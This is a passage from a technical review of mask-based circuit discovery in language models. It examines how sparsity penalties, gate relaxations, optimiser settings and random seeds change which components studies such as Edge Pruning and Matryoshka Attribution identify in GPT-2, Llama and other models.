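Real components rarely copy each other exactly, but similar mechanisms do seem to occur in language models. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates. In an ADDER gate, several edges each contribute separately to the component that receives them. They show that the smallest faithful circuit contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge and any one edge from each OR gate.

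That result holds for the usual kind of search, called noising, in which the model runs on the normal input, everything outside the circuit gets its value from an altered input, and the output must stay normal. In denoising, the model runs on the altered input, everything outside the circuit gets its normal value, and the output must stay altered. Suppose A and B are 1 on the normal input and 0 on the altered one. If they feed an OR gate, leaving either one outside the circuit returns it to 1 and restores the normal output, so the circuit must contain both. If they feed an AND gate, keeping either one at 0 is enough to hold the output at 0, so the circuit needs only one of them. Denoising therefore finds whole OR gates and, at best, fragments of AND gates.

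Chen and colleagues used this difference to sort the edges of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They classed an edge as AND if only the noising search found it, OR if only the denoising search found it, and ADDER if both did. They then removed one or two edges leading into the same component, 30 times for each such component, and measured how far the output moved. Removing one AND edge moved the output about as much as removing two, while removing two ADDER edges moved it clearly more than removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect, although this partly follows from the sorting, since the noising search had already treated those edges as dispensable. The sorting also misclassifies some ADDER edges unless the two searches return circuits of similar size.

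They then compared the gates that ACDC found on IOI with the roles Wang and colleagues had given the heads. OR gates received edges almost exclusively from heads with the same role, while AND gates typically combined different roles. This evidence comes from one search method on one task, but if the pattern holds more widely, a mild penalty mostly thins out the heads within each role. The reported algorithm would then keep its steps, but the head count and any claim about how robust the mechanism is would no longer hold.

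Learned masks also seem to favour some gates. ACDC, which keeps every edge above a threshold, returned nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, whereas learned masks returned far more ADDER edges. Chen and colleagues attribute this to masks scoring each edge by its own effect, which disadvantages gates that depend on several edges. The p/n threshold is consistent with this for AND gates, since every edge adds to the penalty and none works alone.

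Chen and colleagues add the noising and denoising mismatches together. In the worked example, if a failure in either direction adds p to the loss, leaving out one part of either mechanism now adds p. Both mechanisms then stay whole until λ reaches p. In GPT-2 small, on IOI and two other tasks, removing circuits found by the combined search damaged the model more than removing ordinary circuits with the same number of edges, but the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful. The extra OR edges had replaced other edges without noticeably reducing faithfulness. A researcher who checked only faithfulness would have had no reason to prefer one kind of circuit, and Chen and colleagues make the same point about their own method.

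The combined search also made the results less arbitrary. Each method was run with 30 random seeds, and the comparison counted the edges that appeared in only one circuit of each pair. For IOI circuits from Edge Pruning, noising alone produced more of these edges than the combined search did: about 8 more for circuits of 100 edges, about 90 more for 1,000 and about 510 more for 5,000. The difference grew with the circuit, staying at roughly 8% to 10% of its size.

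Backup heads are a less symmetrical kind of redundancy. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small can take over from the main ones, but they may not work as well. Suppose the main head alone reproduces the output perfectly and the backup alone leaves an error of 0.05. The one-head circuits then have total losses of λ and 0.05 + λ, and the best circuit omits the backup at every λ above zero. Repeated runs could therefore agree perfectly on a circuit without the backup. Their agreement would show that the main head is the better choice, but not whether the model also has a backup.

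### How far λ can rise

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* reports a sweep of λ for two models. The researchers trained masks for GPT-2 on IOI, on choosing a pronoun to match a name, and on completing a year so that it is later than one mentioned before it. For Llama-3.2-1B they used the first two tasks. At each λ they recorded the circuit's accuracy, the divergence of its output from the full model's, and the share of the model removed. Accuracy held steady up to a threshold of 0.975 for GPT-2 and about 0.85 for Llama-3.2-1B, then fell sharply. The threshold varied little between tasks on the same model.

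The two thresholds are further apart than they look, because the loss in this study is (1 − λ) times the mismatch plus λ times the size. The weight on size relative to mismatch is therefore λ/(1 − λ), which is 39 at λ = 0.975 and 5.7 at λ = 0.85, so GPT-2 withstood a relative size penalty nearly seven times as strong. For the same reason, these λ values are not comparable with those from a study that leaves the mismatch unscaled.

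Accuracy gives little guidance for choosing λ within the stable range. The researchers used values from 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and task. Between 0.7 and the GPT-2 threshold of 0.975, the sparsity penalty's weight relative to the error term rises about 17-fold, while accuracy barely changes. The circuit can still change a great deal when accuracy doesn't. In the example with one OR and one AND mechanism, the best circuit loses its spare copy as soon as λ is above zero, but the error stays at zero for every λ below 0.25. The sweep measured how much of the model was removed at each λ but not which parts, so it can't show whether something similar happened in GPT-2.

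Circuits with similar accuracy can also differ in how closely they match the full model's output. On IOI, the GPT-2 circuit from this study chose the right name 95.8% of the time, compared with 95.2% for a circuit from Edge Pruning. But the study's circuit had a higher divergence from the full model's output, at 0.466 compared with 0.169 for the Edge Pruning circuit.

What the penalty removed depended on the task. The IOI circuit lost 76% of GPT-2's attention heads and half of its 12 MLP blocks. The year circuit also lost half of the MLP blocks, but it lost 94% of the heads, leaving nine. The pronoun circuit lost about three-quarters of each. The researchers conclude that IOI relies mainly on MLPs. Uneven weighting in the penalty probably doesn't explain this result, because the IOI circuit kept six MLP blocks even though the penalty seems to favour removing them over heads. The size term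 is normalised within each component type, so if the types count equally, removing one of the 12 MLP blocks reduces the term 12 times as much as removing one of the 144 heads.

A sweep by Arora and colleagues shows why no single λ is best for every purpose. They evaluated masks on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with two scores. The benchmark's own score, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Half of that area comes from circuits that keep between 50% and 100% of the components. Their alternative, compactness, measures how often the circuit still ranks the original answer above the altered one. It spaces circuit sizes logarithmically, which gives small circuits much more weight. A stronger penalty or a higher target sparsity raised compactness and lowered CPR.

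When components were ranked by the scores from a single training run, DBM trailed Matryoshka Attribution by 0.59 CPR points on average, and Node Pruning, a version of Edge Pruning that masks whole components, trailed by 0.44. Using a separate mask for each circuit size on the benchmark, trained at a suitable penalty level, reduced both gaps to 0.21 but took roughly 50 times as much training as Matryoshka Attribution. The scores from one run are evidently a poor guide to circuits of other sizes. One likely reason is that the penalty pushes most gates close to 0 or 1, where their order carries little information.

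### Does a stronger penalty trim the circuit or replace it?

Raising λ in DBM mostly removes components from the circuit rather than replacing them. Arora and colleagues trained masks at six to nine levels for each of 12 combinations of task and model. For every pair of levels, they computed nestedness, the extent to which the smaller circuit is contained in the larger one. It averaged 0.97 for DBM, where the levels were L1 coefficients (λ). It averaged 0.90 for Node Pruning, but those levels were target sparsities, so that figure does not describe a change in λ itself.

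The table gives some of the individual results. MCQA is a multiple-choice question task, and ARC-Challenge is a set of difficult school science questions.

| Task and model | DBM, all pairs | Node Pruning, all pairs | Node Pruning, neighbouring levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IOI, Gemma 2 2B | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| MCQA, Gemma 2 2B | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| MCQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
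| ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Mean of all 12 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

For most tasks, then, a stronger penalty mostly removed components from the circuit and added few new ones. The exceptions are larger than their nestedness scores suggest, because chance alone can produce a high score. If the larger circuit keeps half of all components, a random selection of components would score 0.5 on average, and if it keeps 90%, a random selection would score 0.9. This may be why neighbouring levels on Llama 3.1 8B score lower than all pairs together, since the larger circuit in a distant pair tends to contain much more of the model. On MCQA, an average of about a quarter of the components in a smaller circuit were missing from the next larger one. In those cases, raising the target by one step would have added some components to the reported circuit as well as removing others.

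The penalty may not have caused all of those changes, because each penalty level used a separate training run, and runs at the same level can also differ. A fair test would compare how nested the circuits are across levels with how much they overlap across repeated runs at one level.

High nestedness doesn't rule out arbitrary choices either. In the OR example, runs with the same initial values and data may keep copy A at every λ, which would make their circuits perfectly nested. DBM may score higher than Node Pruning partly because its gates have no noise.

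A stronger penalty can also replace one mechanism with another, even when training finds the mask with the lowest loss. Suppose parts A and B together reproduce the output exactly, but neither reduces the error alone, while a third part, C, leaves an error of 0.2 by itself. With a penalty of λ per part, the loss is 2λ for A and B, 0.2 + λ for C, and 1 for the empty circuit. The best circuit is therefore A and B when λ is below 0.2, and C alone when λ is between 0.2 and 0.8. These two circuits share no parts, so their nestedness is 0. A study that reported only one of them would describe a real mechanism in the model and miss the other.

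Matryoshka Attribution can't represent a switch like this because it uses a single ranking. If C comes first, the two-part circuit contains C and either A or B and has an error of 0.2, while A and B together would have no error. If A or B comes first, the one-part circuit is useless. Ordinary masks are highly nested, which suggests that this constraint does little harm for heads and MLP blocks on most of the benchmark's tasks. Arora and colleagues computed these figures for whole components, so the result may not hold for edges or single neurons, where there are more ways to swap one small group for another.

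### How researchers choose λ

Researchers often raise λ until performance drops sharply and choose the value just before the drop, at the knee of the curve. The threshold in the multi-granular sweep is a knee of this kind, although its researchers picked the λ for each task from a few preliminary runs. Using this rule means assuming that a part isn't in the mechanism if removing it doesn't change the curve. In the example with one OR and one AND mechanism, the knee is at λ = 0.25, where the AND mechanism disappears. The spare copy disappears at a much lower λ, but the curve doesn't show this loss because performance stays the same.

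Researchers can instead fix an accuracy floor and take the smallest circuit that stays above it. The result then depends on the mix of test inputs. With a 95% floor, the circuit can leave out the two-part mechanism that matters for 4% of inputs. If the researcher doubled the share of those inputs in the test set, removing the mechanism would lower accuracy by 8 points, so the circuit would have to include it, although the model hadn't changed. Circuit size also depends on which measure the floor uses, as illustrated by the IOI circuits with nearly equal accuracy but very different divergences.

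Other researchers choose λ for readability. Davies and colleagues, for example, settled on a value that left only ten components. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, and accepts this as a legitimate limit on the explanations a study considers. It also argues that readers should treat such a limit as an assumption. They could then conclude that ten components are enough to pass the tests, but not that the model uses only ten. A short list is most likely to leave out the spare copies, backups and rare mechanisms described above.

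Researchers who compare methods often choose regularization settings by benchmark score. Arora and colleagues used an L1 coefficient of 6 for DBM and a target sparsity of 0.5 for Node Pruning because these were the best single settings on the benchmark's test tasks. A target sparsity of 0.5 means removing only half of the components. That suits a score that gives half its weight to circuits containing more than half of the components, but it leaves someone who wants to read the circuit with more than 500 of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,057 components (attention heads, MLP blocks and the input).

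## Does the choice of relaxation change which components are found?

A new relaxation could produce a better or worse circuit, or a different circuit that works equally well. Papers often report which relaxation scores best but not whether relaxations with equal scores select the same components. Arora and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on scores. They changed one part of Matryoshka Attribution at a time and tested each version on the same 12 task-model combinations from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

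### What the benchmark score rewards

The benchmark takes a ranking of components, keeps the top k, ablates the rest, and measures the logit difference d(k) between the original answer and the altered one. Faithfulness at size k is

(d(k) − d(none)) / (d(all) − d(none))

The benchmark computes this at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the components, and joins the points with straight lines. CPR is the area under that curve.

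Circuits that matched the full model at every size would score almost exactly 1. A ranking whose top half does nothing still scores 0.25, because the curve has to climb from 0 to 1 over the remaining half. The best rankings of attention heads and MLP blocks average about 2, so their circuits favor the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. This is presumably because these rankings put the components that push against the right answer last. A high CPR therefore shows that a ranking separates helpful components from harmful ones, but gives little evidence of how closely the circuit matches the model.

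### Soft gates, hard gates and substitute gradients

Matryoshka Attribution normally uses soft gates (sigmoid top-k) both to run the model and to compute the gradient. The other versions run the model with hard gates, compute the gradient from a substitute function, or do both. The table gives the average CPR over the 12 combinations.

| Version | Optimiser | Heads and MLP blocks | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
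| Soft gates with their own gradient | Adam | 2.06 | 6.59 |
| Hard gates with the soft gates' gradient | Adam | 1.96 | 6.88 |
| Soft gates with their own gradient | SGD | 2.00 | 6.36 |
| Hard gates with an identity gradient | SGD | 1.70 | 6.73 |
| Soft gates, ignoring the competition between components | Adam | 1.39 | – |
| Hard concrete gradient | Adam | 0.58 | – |

SGD is plain gradient descent, which moves each score in proportion to its gradient. The identity gradient is the same substitute that BinMask uses.

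Soft gates beat hard gates by an average of 0.10 for heads and MLP blocks, but the whole gap comes from three question-answering tasks on Llama 3.1 8B. The averages are practically equal across the other nine combinations of task and model. Soft gates scored 0.70 higher on one of the three tasks, ARC-Challenge, but it is also the least stable task in the benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.43 across three seeds. For edges, hard gates lead by 0.29, but two tasks on Gemma 2 2B account for nearly nine-tenths of that gap. These results give no general reason to prefer either kind of gate.

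The identity gradient does worse mainly because it sometimes fails completely. It scored 0.25 both on IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B and on subtraction in Llama 3.1 8B, so in both cases a circuit with half of the model's components did nothing useful. On the other ten combinations of task and model, it averaged 1.99, compared with 2.11 for soft gates with the same optimiser. One indispensable component in the lower half of the ranking would be enough to cause this failure.

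No single setting explains the failure on Qwen. When Arora and colleagues drew circuit sizes log-uniformly instead of uniformly, the identity version's score on that task recovered to 1.52, while the score for hard gates with the soft gradient fell from 1.55 to 0.25. Input-times-gradient, which requires no training and estimates each component's effect from the slope at the intact model, also scores 0.25 there. On this task, a slightly wrong gradient seems able to push an essential component far down the ranking.

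Hard concrete gates can still be useful for finding circuits, despite the score of 0.58. Node Pruning uses them both to run the model and to compute the gradient, and it averages about 1.6 on the benchmark's test set, although it trains for 3,000 steps instead of 500. A more likely cause of the 0.58 is that the model runs with one kind of gate while the gradient is computed from another. Clipping in the hard concrete formula may also keep some of the learned scores from updating.

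### Why a biased gradient changes the ranking

With soft gates, each step changes a component's score in proportion to

g(1 − g) · (e − ē)

where g is the component's gate, e is how fast the loss falls as the gate opens, and ē is a weighted average of e over all components. The identity gradient replaces this whole expression with e, measured with hard gates.

The missing factor g(1 − g) determines which circuit sizes count when a component is scored. Suppose half of the training steps use small circuits and half use large ones. Component X has an effect of 0.9 in large circuits and none in small ones, while Y has an effect of 0.4 in both. The identity gradient averages these effects, giving 0.45 for X and 0.4 for Y, so X ranks higher. A researcher who then uses this ranking to pick a small circuit gets X, even though X has no effect in small circuits.

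Soft gates correct this as the two components rise in the ranking. In large circuits, their gates are then close to 1, say 0.99, where g(1 − g) is about 0.01. In small circuits, their gates are near 0.5, where g(1 − g) is 0.25. Ignoring the average ē, Y now gains about 0.10 from one step of each kind and X gains about 0.01, so Y overtakes X. Because of the factor g(1 − g), training compares components at the sizes where the circuit has room for only one of them.

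Hard gates can also hide the effect of components that work only together. If the loss is 1 − ab, where a and b are the gates on components A and B, its slope is −b with respect to a and −a with respect to b. When a hard mask removes both components, both slopes are zero, so there is no gradient to raise either gate. With both gates at 0.3, both slopes are −0.3, and training can raise the gates together.

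### Optimiser settings as hidden regularizers

Researchers usually report the optimiser as a technical detail, yet its settings can favour some components over others much as a penalty does. Adam's first step changes a score by

η · gradient / (|gradient| + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε a small constant. Take two components with gradients of 0.1 and 0.001. At the default ε of 10⁻⁸, both scores move by practically the full η, although one effect is a hundred times larger. At ε = 0.01, the first score moves by 0.91η and the second by 0.09η.

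With a tiny ε, the first step therefore depends only on how often a component's effect is above average, so a weak but consistent component can rise as fast as a strong one. This may also explain the score of 1.39 for the version that ignores competition. Without the average ē, the sign of the gradient depends only on whether a component helps, so all helpful components rise at the same rate and are hard to rank.

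The learning rate limits how far the scores can move from their common starting value of 0. Adam moves a score by at most roughly η per step, so 500 steps at η = 0.05 allow a change of up to about 25. At η = 0.0005 the limit is about 0.25, so the gates would stay nearly uniform throughout training (between 0.44 and 0.56 for a half-sized circuit).

With a low learning rate or a short run, a trained mask gives almost the same ranking as integrated gradients, a method that averages each component's gradient along a path from the fully ablated model to the intact one. This happens even though no term in the loss encourages it. Arora and colleagues prove that the first SGD step is, on average, a weighted version of integrated gradients. In their tests, a version of the method trained with SGD scored 1.33 at a learning rate of 0.05 and 2.00 at the tuned rate of 3, while integrated gradients scored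 1.30. Ten times more training with Adam raised the score from 2.06 to 2.30.

The optimiser also changes which circuit sizes count. SGD keeps the factor g(1 − g), which is small when almost every gate is closed, whereas Adam with a tiny ε cancels it. From the formulas that Arora and colleagues derive for the first step, one can work out how much weight goes to circuits with less than a tenth of GPT-2 small's 157 nodes:

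| Distribution of circuit sizes in training | SGD | Adam, tiny ε |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3% | 10% |
| Log-uniform | 18% | 55% |

For whole heads and MLP blocks, these differences largely disappear by the end of training. SGD and Adam finish with CPRs of 2.00 and 2.06 and the same compactness, 0.48. For edges, SGD has a slightly lower CPR (6.36 against 6.59) but higher compactness (0.93 against 0.83). Switching from Adam to SGD therefore improved the small circuits more than switching from soft to hard gates, which raised compactness only to 0.85.

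### Alternatives to hard concrete sampling

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, kept random gates but drew them differently. Their method, uniform gradient sampling, estimates the probability θ that each edge belongs to the circuit. The edge's gate is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1 with probability θ(1 − θ), and otherwise exactly 0 or 1. At θ = 0.5, the gate is partly open in 25% of draws, compared with 66% for the hard concrete gate of Louizos and colleagues at its midpoint.

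Training uses the slope of the loss with respect to an edge's gate only from draws in which that gate is partly open. The average slope of a curve between 0 and 1 equals its total rise, so averaging over uniform draws estimates the difference in loss between keeping the edge and removing it. This difference matters because the final circuit either keeps or removes each edge. The estimate isn't exact for that circuit because some of the other edges are partly open in the same draws.

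Li and Janson tested uniform and hard concrete sampling on GPT-2 small, using IOI and the year-completion task. At any given number of edges, circuits found with uniform sampling diverged less from the full model, on both tasks and with each of four kinds of ablation. Their best-known figures, 52% fewer edges at a similar divergence or 48% less divergence at a similar size, are for IOI and compare their method with ACDC rather than with hard concrete gates.

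Uniform gradient sampling and Edge Pruning, which uses hard concrete gates, rank differently depending on the score. Arora and colleagues list published results for uniform gradient sampling on three benchmark combinations, next to their own results for Edge Pruning.

| Task and model | CPR: uniform sampling | CPR: Edge Pruning | Compactness: uniform sampling | Compactness: Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
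| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.96 | 3.17 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.98 | 2.21 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| MCQA, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.08 | 3.44 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

Edge Pruning scores much higher than uniform sampling on CPR, but its circuits are much less compact. Uniform sampling's CPRs are near 1, as expected if its circuits closely imitate the model. The training loss probably explains much of this contrast, since Li and Janson minimise the divergence from the full model while Arora and colleagues maximise the logit difference. Ranking the methods by CPR alone would have made Edge Pruning's hard concrete gate look like the better relaxation.

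In *IBCircuit*, Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025) replace each removed signal with Gaussian noise instead of a value from another input. Their gate is a plain sigmoid that mixes a component's output with noise of the same mean and variance. They also tried a hard concrete gate, with everything else unchanged, and compared the attention-head circuits found with each gate on the year task.

Bian and colleagues contradict themselves about the result. They first report that the hard concrete version gave the valid years a higher probability except in circuits with fewer than about 45 heads, but then conclude that the sigmoid version is superior in the larger circuits. Both statements make the better gate depend on circuit size, but the experiment can't settle which gate is better. The effect of the penalty was more consistent. When they replaced their information-based penalty with one on the probability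 of a non-zero gate, the circuits were comparable below about 20 heads and clearly worse at every larger size.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also reports that hard concrete gates did worse than keeping the k largest weights. But that comparison involved training a sparse model from the start, where the weights can adapt to whatever the gates remove. The weights can't adapt when masks are used to find circuits in a frozen model, so the result is weak evidence about that use.

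### Do equal scores mean the same components?

Four versions of Matryoshka Attribution have CPRs between 1.83 and 1.85 on IOI in GPT-2 small: soft gates with Adam, hard gates with Adam, soft gates with SGD, and soft gates with log-uniform circuit sizes. We can't tell from these scores whether the four rank the same heads first. If two rankings differed by 0.5 in faithfulness at every measured size up to 5% of the components and were equally faithful at all larger sizes, their CPRs would differ by less than 0.04. In Llama 3.1 8B, that 5% is about 52 components, which are the ones a researcher would try to interpret.

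There is much less direct evidence on which components each relaxation selects than on how the methods score. For whole heads and MLP blocks, the evidence suggests that different relaxations select similar components. Arora and colleagues compared complete rankings and found that those from DBM, Node Pruning and Matryoshka Attribution were similar, although the methods' gates and size controls all differ. Rankings from gradient methods that scored well were also similar to these. Rankings from the poorly scoring gradient methods differed from Matryoshka Attribution's mainly on MLP blocks and hardly at all on attention heads.

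The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small shows a similar pattern. All three mask methods favour head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), one of the name movers, while integrated gradients and even direct one-at-a-time ablation rank it among the least important. For this head, whether a method trained a mask mattered more than which relaxation it used. The methods all rank the backup name mover 11.2 very low, which contradicts the published circuit.

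Bian and colleagues also checked their circuits against published ones. On IOI, their method recovered the known heads better than Subnetwork Probing, an earlier method with hard concrete gates. The two methods also differ in their penalty and in what replaces a removed head, so the difference in gates may not be the reason for the better recovery.

The results for single neurons are much less reassuring. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used causal interventions to identify neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that help compute sums, months, weekdays and hours. Arora and colleagues tested how many of these neurons each method ranked near the top. Matryoshka Attribution ranked them very highly with SGD or with Adam at ε = 0.01, matching or beating integrated gradients. With Adam at ε = 10⁻⁸, it did no better than chance, and neither did DBM or Node Pruning.

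CPR did not predict this. DBM averages 3.48 on the four tasks and integrated gradients only 1.13, yet integrated gradients found the neurons and DBM didn't. Even within Matryoshka Attribution, the smaller ε had a slightly higher CPR on addition after 50,000 steps, 6.11 against 5.93. Compactness was a better predictor, at 0.23 for DBM and 0.52 for integrated gradients.

DBM and Node Pruning both missed the neurons, but both ran with ε = 10⁻⁸, the setting that made Matryoshka Attribution miss them, so the comparison can't show whether the relaxation or the optimiser was responsible. A cleaner experiment would keep the optimiser, loss and score fixed and vary only the gate. It would then compare the overlap between circuits found with different gates to the overlap between repeated runs with the same gate.

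### What a penalty-free ranking still depends on

Matryoshka Attribution avoids some of these problems by producing a single ranking. Researchers don't have to justify a choice of λ, target sparsity or cutoff, and they can show how their explanation changes with circuit size.

The ranking still depends on how often training samples each circuit size. For the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, switching from uniform to log-uniform sampling of sizes lowered the average CPR from 6.22 to 3.90 and raised compactness from 0.56 to 0.62. A researcher who wants a circuit small enough to read would prefer the log-uniform ranking, although it scores much worse on CPR, the benchmark's own metric.

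The choice of loss matters at least as much as the choice of relaxation. Arora and colleagues trained the same soft gates with five losses on ten tasks. Maximising the logit difference gave a CPR of 1.67, while minimising the divergence from the full model gave 0.98. Compactness was between 0.52 and 0.53 for all five losses. These two losses favour different components. A head that reduces the logit difference belongs in a circuit meant to imitate the model, but it should rank last when the goal is to maximise that difference.

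The choice of ablation can also affect whether a ranking finds known neurons. When Arora and colleagues set removed components to zero instead of to their values on an altered input, the rankings no longer recovered the layer 18 neurons consistently. On the months task, these neurons still ranked highly with Adam but not with SGD.

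## How much do noise and random seeds change the circuit?

To interpret a difference between two circuits, researchers need to know how much circuits from repeated runs of the same method differ. They can measure this by repeating a run with a new seed, the number that fixes its random choices. In the experiments below, a new seed usually changes a circuit's size and faithfulness very little, but it often changes which components the circuit contains.

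### Where the randomness comes from

Mask training can be random in four ways. Many relaxations add noise to every gate at every step, the gates may start from random values, and the training examples usually come in a random order. The fourth source is that graphics processors (GPUs) don't always add numbers in the same order, and rounding makes the order matter. In single precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting before adding gives 1.

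One seed often controls the gate noise, the starting values and the data order together, so changing it can't show which of them matters. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence on each factor separately, from masks trained on DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. For each image class, such as American alligators, the mask selects the nodes needed to reproduce the model's decision about whether an image belongs to that class. A typical circuit contains about 15% of the model's 74,160 nodes. The gates are always fully on or off, with no added noise.

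Two identical runs on a GPU still differed in about 3% of node decisions, or roughly 2,200 nodes. If the two circuits were the same size, their overlap (IoU) was about 0.82. With hard gates, a tiny rounding error can push a score across zero, which switches a whole component on or off and changes the gradients for all the others.

The starting scores were also nearly equal. Zhang drew them from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, about as far as one optimiser step can move a score. Yet two extractions with the same image order produced circuits of similar size that overlapped by only 0.65. Hardware alone probably doesn't explain an overlap that low, so the starting scores are a likely cause. Zhang therefore compares the sizes of circuits and the share of nodes they have in common, but not the identities of individual nodes.

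The order of the images had a large effect on circuit size, but only when it was systematic. For six classes, Zhang compared circuits in the original model with circuits in a version with 90% of its weights pruned. With shuffled images, the pruned model's circuits were larger by 2.1 percentage points of all nodes, and a second shuffle gave 2.3. When every pass through the data showed all images of the class before the others, the difference rose to 7.8 points. With the same order and a new seed for the gates, it was 7.3. Someone who varied only the seed would have thought the larger difference was reliable, because every run would have used the same sorted order.

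### What a larger noise scale does

The noise scale controls how far each gate deviates from the value its score alone would give. With more noise, training samples a wider range of subsets. This can help when two components are useful only together, since a random draw sometimes opens both gates.

Noise also pushes gates towards 0 or 1. If the mismatch is (1 − z)² and the gate z has mean m and variance v, the expected mismatch is (1 − m)² + v. For a gate that averages 0.7, a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the expected mismatch from 0.09 to 0.10, and a standard deviation of 0.3 raises it to 0.18. Training can avoid this extra loss by moving the gate's score so far from the middle that clipping holds the gate at 0 or 1.

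But noise also makes small differences between components harder to detect. Suppose that keeping component A lowers the loss by 0.02 more than keeping component B, but fluctuations in the other gates give each step's estimate of this difference a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaged over 3,000 independent steps, the estimate ranks B above A in about 1% of runs. If a larger noise scale doubles the standard deviation to 1, that rises to 14%. A model with thousands of edges has many differences this small, and more of the resulting choices depend on the seed as the noise grows.

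Arora and colleagues tested the effect of noise on versions of Matryoshka Attribution that run the model with hard gates. They added Gumbel noise to the scores before selecting the top k components, so each step runs a randomly chosen circuit that is more likely to include high-scoring components. If two scores differ by 0.5 and the noise scale is c, the lower-scoring component ranks higher in 1/(1 + e^(0.5/c)) of draws, which is under 1% for c = 0.1 and 38% for c = 1.

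The table gives averages over the benchmark's 12 combinations of task and model. As before, CPR mainly rewards large circuits and compactness small ones.

| Version with hard gates | CPR: no noise | CPR: noise | Compactness: no noise | Compactness: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity gradient, uniform circuit sizes | 1.70 | 1.46 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Identity gradient, log-uniform circuit sizes | 1.81 | 1.35 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
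| Soft gates' gradient, uniform circuit sizes | 1.96 | 1.62 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

Noise lowered average CPR in all three versions, but it prevented some complete failures. With the identity gradient and uniform sizes, it raised the score from 0.25 to 1.45 on IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and from 0.25 to 1.19 on subtraction in Llama 3.1 8B. On the other ten model-task combinations, the average fell from 1.99 to 1.49. These results are consistent with noise giving an essential component more chances to rise but making the rest harder to rank. The effect of noise on compactness depended on the gradient used.

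A noise scale is also hard to interpret without the learning rate. When the identity version uses plain gradient descent and no noise, the learning rate doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies every score by the same number. With noise, doubling the learning rate has the same effect on the ranking as halving the noise scale.

Standard Matryoshka Attribution has no gate noise, and every score starts at 0, so the seed mainly affects the examples and the random circuit sizes. When Arora and colleagues ran it with three seeds, the average CPR was 2.03 (standard deviation 0.04) and the average compactness was 0.48 (standard deviation 0.001). Individual tasks could vary much more. For ARC-Challenge in Llama 3.1 8B, the CPR was 2.99 in the main results but averaged 2.50 across the three seeds, so the other two must have averaged about 2.26. Even runs with equal scores may rank different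 components first.

### Twelve seeds of Edge Pruning

Bhaskar and colleagues did compare the components themselves. They ran Edge Pruning, which uses noisy hard concrete gates, with 12 seeds on each of three GPT-2 small tasks, at target sparsities of 97.5% for IOI, 99.0% for completing a year and 97.0% for choosing a pronoun. Size and faithfulness were nearly the same across seeds. The overlap between circuits, measured over all 66 pairs for each task, was generally between 0.5 and 0.7, which they describe as "usually high, but far from 1".

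Two circuits of equal size share 67% of their edges at an overlap of 0.5 and 82% at an overlap of 0.7. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges, so an IOI circuit at 97.5% sparsity has roughly 810. Circuits from two seeds would then share 540 to 670 edges, and each would have another 140 to 270 that the other lacks. A researcher who interpreted an edge from one circuit would have a good chance of describing something that the next run leaves out.

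Pairwise overlap doesn't determine how many edges appear in every run. Suppose each pair of circuits shares 75% of its edges, for an overlap of 0.6. Three-quarters of each circuit could be a fixed core, with the rest changing completely from run to run. Or each run could pick three-quarters of the edges in a common pool at random, in which case only about 4% of a circuit's edges (0.75¹¹) would appear in all 12 runs. Counting how often each edge appears would distinguish the two cases.

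Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some components may be vital and others redundant. A separate test on four of their circuits fits this explanation. They removed each edge in turn from both the circuit and the full model, and measured how much the output of each network changed. Edges that mattered in the full model also mattered in the circuit. But removing some edges made no difference to the full model and had a small effect on the circuit, possibly because the circuit lacks their backups.

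Redundancy probably explains only part of the difference between circuits. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with 30 seeds on IOI and found that searching for whole OR gates reduced the difference between two 1,000-edge circuits by about 90 edges. At an overlap of 0.5 to 0.7, two circuits of that size differ by about 350 to 670 edges. If the two studies are comparable, arbitrary choices within OR gates account for perhaps a seventh to a quarter of the difference. Some of the rest may be edges that matter so little that noise determines whether they stay.

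### A method that always gives the same answer

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) got a very different result in *Circuit Compositions*. They trained a small transformer with 58 million parameters on ten ways of editing a string, such as reversing it, and masked its individual neurons. Their method, continuous sparsification, adds no noise to the gates. For "prepend", which places the second of two strings before the first, five seeds gave an overlap of 1.0. Mondorf and colleagues report that the method also converged reliably to the same mask on the other tasks.

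Two circuits overlap somewhat by chance, and larger circuits overlap more. Two random sets that each contain a share f of all components overlap by about f/(2 − f) on average. The prepend circuit keeps 39% of the neurons, so its chance overlap is much higher than that of the Edge Pruning circuits.

| Runs | What changed | Overlap | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskar and colleagues, GPT-2 small | Seed | 0.5 to 0.7 | About 0.01 |
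| Zhang, DeiT-III | Nothing except hardware rounding | About 0.82 | About 0.08 |
| Zhang, DeiT-III | Repeated extraction, same image order | 0.65 | Below 0.1 |
| Mondorf and colleagues, prepend | Seed | 1.0 | 0.24 |

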